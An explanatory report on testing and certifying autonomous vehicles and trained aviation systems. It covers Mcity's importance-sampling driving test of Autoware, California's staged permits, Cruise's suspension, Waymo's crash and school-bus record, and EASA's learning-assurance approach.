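Importance sampling is a statistical method for studying rare events, and banks use it in stress tests. The examiners make dangerous events more frequent than they are in nature, and then count each result for less to make up for it. The weight of a lap is its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test:

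estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of the weights of the laps that ended in a crash

where *n* is the total number of laps.

Here is a made-up example. In natural traffic, somebody runs a red light in front of the car on one lap in 10,000. The examiners raise this to one lap in 10, so each of these laps has a weight of

0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001.

They run 1,000 laps. About 100 include a red-light runner, and the car crashes in 40 of those. It does not crash on the other 900. The estimate is

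(40 × 0.001) / 1,000 = 0.00004,

or four crashes per 100,000 laps. This is the right answer: a red-light runner appears on 0.01% of natural laps, the car crashes 40% of the time when one does, and multiplying the two gives 0.00004. In natural traffic, the examiners would have needed about a million laps to see 40 such crashes.

The other 900 laps each have a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. If the car had crashed on one of them, that crash would have added 0.0011 to the estimate, about 28 times as much as all 40 red-light crashes together. By the rule of three, 900 laps without a crash rule out only crash rates above about one in 300. The method therefore saves time in testing for dangers that the examiners know how to provoke, but hardly any for the rest. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can still be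 far off.

In the real test, the simulator does this at every time step. It scores each nearby vehicle by multiplying the chance that a human driver would make a given move by the chance that the move would cause a crash. It then picks the vehicle with the highest score and makes that vehicle's dangerous moves up to 3,000 times as likely, capping their probability at 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. The other vehicles drive normally. The weight for the whole lap is the product of the weights of all the steps.

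The simulator estimates whether a move would cause a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It therefore concentrates on situations that would be dangerous for a human driver. If the software has a weakness that no human driver has, the simulator may expose it no more often than ordinary traffic would.

### Crash rate and faults

After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate.

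The true crash rate could be higher. To simplify the test, the researchers skipped the part of Autoware that interprets camera and sensor data, and told the software exactly where every other vehicle was. The human crash rate includes crashes caused by failing to see something, so the comparison favors Autoware. The researchers also excluded laps on which the car got stuck. The gap between Autoware and human drivers is so large that neither choice changes the conclusion. A week or so of ordinary test driving would probably be enough to find out that a car crashes every 332 miles, without importance sampling. The method becomes valuable when a car is nearly as safe as a human driver, and Autoware was far from that.

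The test also revealed specific faults. At one small roundabout, another vehicle sometimes edged in as the car approached. Autoware planned a new path around it, encountered an unknown error, and stopped permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it. The test clearly improved the system, but Liu and colleagues give only one crash rate for Autoware, so we can't tell how much safer the fix made it.

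A second fault was that Autoware did not yield when it had the right of way. If an aggressive driver pushed into a roundabout, the car reacted only once the other vehicle was in its path, which led to several crashes. A third fault was that the car stopped in the middle of an intersection to let a vehicle facing a red light pass, because the software that predicts other vehicles' movements did not account for traffic lights. The developers had already listed this fault in the manual.

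The roundabout fault also casts doubt on the first part of the examination. In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to each pass. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and that this holds over a smaller range for harder cases. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero. But the roundabout fault appeared in some positions and not in others very similar to them. If a system can fail in such a small range of positions, it can pass every case on the grid and still have faults between them, so the stated confidence will be too high.

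### Real cars on the track

Liu and colleagues also tested two real cars at the Mcity track. One, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5, faced two scenarios from the licensing test: a vehicle turning left across its path and a child stepping into the road. The tests used dummies on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over without damage. The Tesla passed all five cases in each scenario, whereas Autoware had failed both scenarios in simulation.

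With only ten cases, a clean record would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if the cases had been a random sample of such encounters. Liu and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help. It does demonstrate that, but it leaves open whether the Tesla would have passed the other 12 scenarios.

The other car was a Lincoln running Autoware. It drove around the real track while its software received data about simulated traffic, so that only one physical vehicle was at risk. It had various crashes, as it had in the full simulation. In one, a simulated driver ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but not enough. The match is some evidence that the simulation represents the car's steering and brakes accurately, but little evidence that the simulated drivers behave like real ones, because the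 same simulator produced them in both tests.

### The case for a driving test

Part of the case is about trust. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. This is plausible because most adults have taken a driving test and know roughly what a pass means, while few could say what compliance with an engineering standard involves.

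A test should build trust only if it deserves that trust. In a Hyundai promotional film, a driving examiner with over 25 years of experience assessed the company's robotaxi and praised it. The company's press release said that a human driver had simulated parts of the autonomous driving, as InsideEVs reported in *Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Passes Simulated Driving Test In Las Vegas*. A viewer could easily become more confident in the car without having learned anything about it.

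Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, has also made a practical case for a national test in the United States. He told Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, that American regulation was reactive and left companies to certify themselves, while Europe and China already had third parties test the vehicles. He said a company ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic test "small cake". Liu accepted that no test could prevent every crash, but the purpose, as with human drivers, would be to keep incompetent vehicles off the road. Autoware's results suggest that a test can do this.

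In 2015 Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, also at Michigan, had argued for a licensing test. The University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* summarises their reasoning that makers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will vary in ability as people do. Nobody had yet tested such cars thoroughly in snow, and the cars might not recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line.

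But Sivak and Schoettle rejected one part of the human model. Practising on quiet roads prepares a teenager for busy ones, but they said a self-driving car either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not, and experience elsewhere won't help. They still supported restricted licences for cars whose makers were confident about everything except, for example, snow and darkness. Such cars could take a test without snow or darkness, get a provisional licence that excluded those conditions, and take the full test after an upgrade.

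Competence in a trained system is often a matter of degree. In 2025 Autoware handled 32 cut-ins and failed 14, which suggests that "either has it or does not" is too simple. Developers can also use data from one place to retrain a car for another. The advice about licences still holds, because it depends only on testing the car in the conditions where it will drive.

### Objections

Peng warned in Mcity's 2019 proposal that if a test's speeds and distances are fixed, a company can tune its car to pass, and the result may reveal very little about how the car would handle different ones. Peng wanted examiners to choose them at random while giving every car the same mix of easy and hard cases. The 2025 licensing test instead uses a fixed grid, and Liu and colleagues have published the code, so a developer could rehearse the exact cases in the test. The simulated town is harder to train for because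 the traffic differs on every lap, although the streets stay the same.

How much it matters that developers can rehearse a driving test depends on what a pass is meant to show. In 2025 the Technical University of Munich and its partners offered a symbolic "Autonomous Driver Licence", for which the inspection company DEKRA would test cars before demonstration rides at a motor show. According to the university's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025), entrants received detailed maps and sensor recordings of the route in advance. That is reasonable preparation for driving that route, but a pass would be weak evidence of how a car would drive on a street its developers had never seen.

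Another objection is that simulated traffic may be unrealistic. Peng avoided simulation, partly because companies use incompatible software and guard it closely. Testing the Tesla on a track limited the team to ten cases, compared with more than 2,000 runs in the simulated licensing test. Liu and colleagues name two gaps between simulation and reality, the sensor data and the behaviour of the simulated people. I expect the second to be harder to close, because the recordings and crash statistics mostly describe people reacting to other human drivers, and people may react differently to a hesitant driverless car.

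Weather limits the test too. Peng noted that no existing facility could provide controlled weather and lighting for a large number of scenarios. Autoware's test covered only dry daylight, so even a perfect score would have been no evidence of how well it drives on a wet night.

In *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016), the software safety researcher Philip Koopman raised the most fundamental objection, that passing a road test is only half of what earns a person a licence. The other half is being 16. A 12-year-old who drives brilliantly and knows every rule still can't have one, because we also expect drivers to notice when something is wrong, stay out of danger, improvise, and allow for other people's mistakes. A short road test doesn't measure these abilities, so examiners rely on the candidate's age instead, and a car has no equivalent.

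The Mcity examination addresses part of Koopman's concern. It is far longer than a human driving test, it includes aggressive drivers, and it exposed a car that crashed because it didn't yield when it had the right of way. That failure is close to what Koopman means by immaturity. But the examination didn't test whether the car could recognize situations it couldn't handle, which Koopman considered a particular weakness of these systems. It could hardly have tested this for Autoware's sensors, since the examiners had bypassed them.

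Koopman proposed examining how the developers built the car. A crash during a road test can show that a car is unsafe, but a clean drive doesn't show that it is safe. Engineers test other software that lives depend on, but they also examine how rigorously its makers specified, designed and checked it. Koopman suggested treating that rigour as the machine's equivalent of being 16, and wanted evidence of it before a car received even a learner's permit.

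## California's staged permits and Waymo's record

Companies already need something like a learner's permit to test driverless cars in California. It comes from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers. The DMV has regulated these tests since 2014 and adopted a much fuller set of rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. It must cover a minimum distance at both testing stages and support its applications with a safety case. The DMV relies on the company's own records and arguments, unlike the Mcity examiners, who tested Autoware themselves.

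### The three stages

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a company to test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating conditions as closely as practicable before they go on public roads. The company can then apply to test there with a safety driver, who must know the system's limits and have a good driving record, including no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. This resembles a doctor's supervised practice, except that the company chooses and trains the supervisor.

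The minimum distances depend on the vehicle. The table combines the testing rules with those in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for vehicles meant to drive with nobody at the wheel.

| Before the company may apply to | Cars and other light vehicles | Trucks over 10,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
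| Deploy | 50,000 miles without a driver | 500,000 miles without a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Widen the approved conditions | 25,000 more miles | 250,000 more miles, at least 50,000 of them in California |

California previously excluded heavy trucks altogether. A truck company may now drive up to 400,000 of its first 500,000 miles in other states if it files the same reports for them. The wording for deployment is less clear. It allows up to 400,000 out-of-state miles "on either" testing permit, which could mean 400,000 in total. But it also requires at least 100,000 California miles at each stage, which fits an allowance of 400,000 per stage.

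Miles driven in another state count only if the conditions there matched or were comparable to the intended ones. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that comparable conditions share features such as road type, speed, climate and signs. The department decides case by case whether conditions are comparable, which is a judgement about distribution shift.

The rule in the last row of the table works like the widening licence that Tate and colleagues proposed for drones. Even a company with a good record needs fresh approval to add a new area or type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, change the hours of operation, or lift a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog.

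In addition to a DMV permit, robotaxi companies must meet the requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules do not change, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### What 50,000 miles can show

California does not require the 50,000 miles to be free of crashes, but suppose that they are. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the crash rate is

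3 / 50,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per mile,

or one crash every 16,700 miles. The human rate that Liu and colleagues used in Michigan was about 3 × 10⁻⁶, or one crash every 333,000 miles. A perfect record over 50,000 miles is therefore compatible with a car that crashes 20 times as often as a human driver.

If a car crashes *k* times as often as a human driver, its chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash is about e^(−0.15*k*). Even a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have a 22% chance. A car as safe as a human driver would have an 86% chance, so a rule that required a perfect record would reject about one in seven such cars, which would be a reason not to require one.

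The threshold can still detect a very unsafe car. Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles in Mcity's simulated traffic, a rate that would produce about 150 crashes in 50,000 miles. For heavy trucks, 500,000 miles without a crash lower the limit to 6 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, twice the Michigan rate. But the Michigan rate describes ordinary traffic, and human truck drivers may have a different one.

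There are two reasons to read even these limits cautiously. First, the safety driver in the first stage takes over when something looks dangerous, so a crash-free record reflects the car and driver together. Only the second 50,000 miles test the car without someone at the wheel. Second, the miles must be spread across all the operating conditions. If 5% of them are in rain, that is just 2,500 miles, and driving those without a crash rules out only crash rates above one per 830 miles.

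The department therefore also asks for events that happen more often than crashes. Companies must report hard braking when they apply to test without a driver or to deploy driverless cars. For testing, they must also report any malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. For deployment, they must also report each time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and somebody had to retrieve it or drive it away. The malfunction reports replace an older measure, the "disengagement", which included every time the system was switched off. Companies objected that many of these were routine, and the DMV agreed. The change removes many uninformative reports, but it may also remove some useful evidence. If a safety driver takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist, the company might not regard that as a malfunction.

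### What the safety case has to add

The mileage can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, so most of the argument has to come from the safety case. California requires the safety case to show that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk and to cover five subjects: component failures, inadequacies in the design even when everything works as designed, risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity, and day-to-day operations.

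To address the 5% of miles driven in rain, for example, a company might describe tests on a wet track, simulations of thousands of wet journeys, and a monitor that stops the car when its sensors can no longer see far enough. The rules also invite, but do not require, the company to explain how its tests cover dangerous situations that nobody has identified yet. Importance sampling could make the simulations more efficient, at least for dangers that the simulator can produce.

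This partly meets Koopman's demand for evidence of how developers built the car. A company must explain how it manages safety, maintains its fleet, trains its remote staff and investigates accidents, none of which a road test would reveal.

But the company submits only a description of its safety case. The DMV decided against collecting all the supporting evidence, which it said could be highly technical and very long. Officials may therefore find it hard to recognize a weak test if the company describes it well. The department may consult outside experts, who must keep commercial information confidential. It sets no required crash rate and no single engineering standard, so two companies could use quite different methods and both get approval. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the department's approach "preserves the self-certification model".

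Another gap is that new versions of the driving software are not on the lists of changes that need fresh approval, which include new car models and new hours of operation. An earlier draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change, but the department dropped this after companies said it was unclear what counted as material. The department can still request the latest description, and it can immediately suspend a company for deploying autonomous functions it had not disclosed. However, a deployment permit has no expiry date, so a company that never expands may never face another full review, even if it has replaced most of its software.

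### Restricting and withdrawing a permit

The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's operations without revoking its permit. It can cut the number of cars, shrink the area, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours, or require a safety driver again. The department's announcement also mentions speed limits, which the rules do not list but their wording would allow. If a hazard is imminent, the department can impose a restriction immediately. The company can get the restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has dealt with the problem.

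The DMV's power to restrict when a fleet operates is useful because a regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down may hesitate to use it for a moderate fault. If a fleet drives well except in heavy rain, the DMV can take it off the road when it rains heavily.

The most serious test of the power to withdraw a permit came in 2023, before these rules. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August, after one of them collided with a fire engine, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

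Pulling over is right after most collisions, but it was disastrous here because the car did not detect the person underneath it. A company could drive millions of test miles without encountering that situation.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise and the department disagreed about whether Cruise had shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, which put it back at the first stage. Days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and then recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

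The suspension shows that a state can withdraw a licence quickly and that this can have effects well beyond its borders. The fleet reduction in August had lowered the number of cars on the road but had not addressed this fault. The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company for facts. Under the current rules, the state can suspend a licence immediately if the company misrepresents safety information or if the state determines that the cars pose an imminent hazard. It can suspend a licence with 30 days' notice if the company fails to answer an official request for information.

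### Waymo's record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and its taxis have now driven enough miles to give a meaningful crash rate. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta.

Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. These figures count every such crash in which another vehicle or person touched a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault.

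A 50,000-mile threshold does little to distinguish a driver with Waymo's injury-crash rate from one with the human rate. The chance of covering that distance without an injury crash is 97% at Waymo's rate and 83% at the human rate.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that driverless car companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas on similar roads, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since a taxi spends more time downtown than the average car does, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

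The second adjustment raises the human crash rate, but Waymo's rate is well below the human one even without it. The human rate would then be about 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also finds reductions of 95% for serious injuries and 82% for crashes that set off an airbag, and it makes no such adjustment for either.

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of its total, where human drivers would have had 169. The figures don't separate crashes in which Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which it was hit from behind, but a driverless car has only limited control over the driver behind it.

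The record has other limits. Waymo is reporting on itself, although it publishes a list of the federal reports so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Its count of serious injuries depends on police reports, so it may omit a recent crash until the police release their report. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. The total combines years of driving by successive versions of the software, so it is only indirect evidence about the version now on the road.

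Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the human death rate. Waymo has now driven almost that many miles, but its main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show whether Waymo matches that rate.

### The Insurance Institute's study and Austin

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers started with the federal reports from all the companies. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes with the automation engaged, they kept 22%.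 Waymo accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them in cars with no driver.

Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring, but both rely on reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. The results for individual cities agree less closely.

| City | IIHS: crashes serious enough to report to police, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any reported injury, through June 2026 |
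|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | not included | 87% fewer |

The Austin result is most likely due to chance. Waymo began limited operation there in 2024, the last year of the study, and IIHS describes the sample as relatively small. For example, if human drivers would be expected to have 1.92 crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two, Waymo's figure would be 4% higher. But a car that was twice as safe as a human driver would still have two or more crashes over that distance about a quarter of the time.

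It's also possible that Waymo did worse in Austin at first because its software had less experience of the city's roads. Its later figures suggest that any such problem did not last, at least for injuries. Over 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo had about 11 injury crashes, compared with the 68 or so it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. But these figures use a different measure and cover a longer period, so they can't show that the 2024 result was a fluke.

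The difference in San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo has driven much further there. Part of it is probably because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property. Part may come from Waymo's adjustment for driving in busier districts. Waymo estimates the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

Waymo's own crash rates are better evidence than the percentages of how far its competence carries over from one city to another. They range only from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its estimates for human drivers range from 1.95 to 6.71. So the same system has performed about equally well in five cities that are quite different for human drivers. None of the five has long, snowy winters, so the record is weak evidence of how Waymo would do in Minneapolis.

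No one can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors. The federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage, which should make it possible to calculate crash rates in that state.

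### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its stop sign extended and red lights flashing. In September 2025 somebody filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Austin's school district had been recording the same violation with cameras on its buses since the start of the school year.

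By mid-November Waymo had installed updated software across its fleet, but the Austin district reported more violations afterwards. On 10 December Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to change their software, without taking them off the road. On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding, and two days later the district reported a further violation involving a bus on a special-needs route.

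NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January 12 case in detail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The bus had stopped just before 8 a.m. with its lights flashing and its stop signs out. The Waymo, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

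The car had stopped correctly and sent the right query to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. Because the immediate error was the worker's, a better bus detector might not have prevented it, unless it made the query unnecessary. Five other vehicles also passed the bus at that stop, so Waymo's car behaved no worse than much of the traffic around it. Even so, a wrong answer defeats the purpose of having a remote worker. Waymo operates a system of software and people, and a test of the software alone would have missed this fault.

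California's rules deal with this only in part. A company must train remote workers and certify them for each type of request before they answer it. The DMV had proposed a permit for each worker, but dropped the idea for those who only advise the car, partly because they change jobs often. It kept the permit for those who drive cars remotely.

None of these violations appears in Waymo's crash statistics, because none of them caused a crash. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. The mileage thresholds might not reveal the problem either. Stopped school buses are common at certain times on certain streets, so a company that drove its 50,000 miles during the summer holidays might meet hardly any. California now lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation, so regulators can learn of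 such cases before anyone is injured.

The update may have made violations much rarer, even though some still occurred in January. To find out, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met and how many they passed, both before and after the update. Showing that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in a violation would take about 3,000 proper stops in a row. As of its preliminary report of 3 March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause and was still investigating the January case together with the earlier ones in Austin.

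Keeping Waymo's cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off pupils would have been a simpler way to protect the children in the meantime. The Austin school district asked Waymo to do this in November 2025, and Waymo declined. In California, the DMV could now impose that restriction itself and keep it in place until the company produced data showing that the repair had worked.

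## Certifying how a system was built: aviation and the EU AI Act

Aviation regulators have long asked for evidence of rigorous engineering as well as good test results, as Koopman did of the makers of driverless cars. Engineers call the confidence they gain from such evidence "process assurance". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now extending process assurance to trained systems, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act relies on a version of it well beyond aviation.

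### The limits of flight testing

The rules for large passenger aircraft tolerate a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by trial would take

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion flight hours

without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, of the American space agency NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected an obvious shortcut, which is to install several separately written versions of a program and let them vote. Testers would need just as impractical an amount of time to show that the versions do not fail together.

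The limits are looser for failures that do less harm.

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |

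Regulators give each program an assurance level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, and they require far more checking at level A than at level D. They do not ask software makers to prove that a program meets these rates. Still, the table shows that trials could help at levels C and D, where a developer could test the rate directly if the simulated flights resembled real ones closely enough. At levels A and B, most of the confidence has to come from something other than trials.

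### Tracing a requirement to its code

Under the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), engineers start with a requirement, break it into more detailed requirements, write code for each and test the result. They record how these items are linked, so a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code to the requirement that justifies it.

Suppose the software must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. At level A, the tests must show that each of the code's two conditions can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough. The warning should sound at 400 feet with the gear up. It should not sound at 600 feet with the gear up, which shows that height matters, or at 400 feet with the gear down, which shows that the gear matters.

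Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests ran, which helps conventional certification catch behaviour that nobody asked for. If a programmer left in a line that silences the warning on Sundays, the three tests, done on a Tuesday, would never trigger it. The coverage report would flag the line, and a reviewer would find no requirement for it.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this does not work for a neural network, a trained model made of many simple connected units. The developers of a network that finds runways in camera images never write down what a runway looks like in pixels, and none of the network's internal numbers, or weights, stands for "runway", so a reviewer has nothing to trace. Coverage is also uninformative, because every input passes through the whole network to some degree, so a single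 test can score 100%. Full coverage therefore would not reveal that the network had learned to mistake a wet motorway for a runway.

The aviation industry broadly accepts this diagnosis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by an engineering standards body, explains why existing standards are unreliable for AI. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that requirements may not fully describe how a trained system will behave. Engineers can still use part of the old method, though. They can trace the ordinary software that loads the network and does its arithmetic, and they can write requirements for the network as a whole, such as how often it must find the runway.

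### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which it described in detail in a March 2024 concept paper. The developer must check the data and the training about as rigorously as engineers already check requirements and code. One of EASA's case studies was a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway. A similar system, with made-up numbers, can illustrate the steps.

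The developer first defines the operating conditions. For a runway detector, these include light, visibility, distance, angle of approach, and camera effects such as blur from vibration. The developer sets a range for each condition, and one range can depend on another. For example, the detector might have to work from three miles away in clear air but only from one mile in haze. The detector may be designed for a narrower set of conditions than the aircraft system around it, in which case something else must take over outside those conditions. Experts review the list because a condition that nobody thought of will probably be missing from every later step.

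The developer next specifies how accurate the images and labels in the data must be, records where each image came from, and checks that the collection covers the operating conditions. One way to check coverage is to divide every condition into ranges and count the images in each combination. With six conditions and ten ranges each, there are a million combinations, and many will be empty. EASA's minimum for measuring the finished model's performance is that the tests cover every pair of conditions. Six conditions make 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of ranges, so there are 1,500 combinations to cover. These tests would catch a drone that can handle wind or trees but not both. They could miss failures that require three conditions at once, such as a detector that fails only when low sun, a wet surface and faded markings coincide.

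The developer splits the images into three sets: one to train the model, one to choose between versions, and one for the final test. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. A developer could meet this condition and still train on one video frame and test on another taken a thirtieth of a second later, which is practically the same image. A stricter developer would keep whole flights, or whole airports, out of the training set.

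During training, the developer records the model's structure, the training method, the starting values and the results, so that someone else could repeat the process. The model must not change after that. EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in use, although Tate and colleagues designed much of their 2016 licensing framework for such systems.

### How well will the model generalise?

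The hardest step is to show that the model will do about as well in service as it did in development. EASA asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on the difference between the two error rates that holds with a stated probability. One classical formula depends on the number of training examples, *N*, and on *d*, a measure of how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit:

gap < √( [*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)] / *N* )

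Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. For a fairly small model with *d* = 10,000, a million training images and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.23. A detector with a 1% error rate in training could then have a 24% error rate in service, so the bound is useless as a guarantee. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would require more than 1.2 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

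Testing the finished model on fresh images gives a much better bound, because the bound no longer depends on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)) for *n* independent test images. With 15,000 images and the same δ, that is one percentage point. But if the developer sees the result, retrains the model and tests it again on the same images, the bound no longer holds. EASA warns that the developer may then need a new test set, for much the same reason that Flexner objected to repeating examination questions from year to year.

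Both bounds apply only if the images in service come from the same mixture of conditions as those in development, and both describe an average. If 2% of landings take place in fog and the detector misses the runway in half of them, fog adds only one percentage point to its overall error rate. So the developer also has to test unusual conditions separately, add noise to the images, and look for inputs that an adversary might use to fool the model.

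Developers must test a model again after installing it in an aircraft, because they train it on powerful computers and may have to round its weights to fit it on the aircraft's hardware. In service, the system must monitor whether its inputs are still within the operating conditions, estimate its own confidence, and record enough data for engineers to notice gradual changes. For a few sensor readings, monitoring can simply mean comparing them with their limits. For camera images, EASA suggests a second detector that recognises unfamiliar scenes, which also needs testing.

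EASA concedes that all this may leave the inner workings of a network unclear, and expects developers to address the remaining risk in other ways. It also does not allow trained components at level A or B. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for a part by duplicating it or surrounding it with other safeguards, but EASA does not allow that reduction within trained components. The caution makes sense for duplicates, since two networks trained on the same images are likely to miss the same runways.

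### The European proposal and the joint standard

The concept paper is guidance, not law, though EASA can apply its objectives to a particular aircraft project through special conditions (Bezzecchi et al.). The agency published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and is meant to maintain aviation's current level of safety. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its replies. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

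EASA is widening the scope of its guidance gradually, as in staged testing. Level 1 systems advise a person, who then acts. Level 2 systems may act on their own, but a person oversees and can override them. At Level 3, the person is remote or absent. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time, and took comments on it until 12 August.

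Rules of this kind usually rely on an industry standard for the details. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing one since 2019, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In the August 2025 slides *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the committee reported about 1,800 comments on one draft and planned to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, at level C or below. That matches EASA's present limit, and level C is also roughly where testing the failure rate directly becomes practical.

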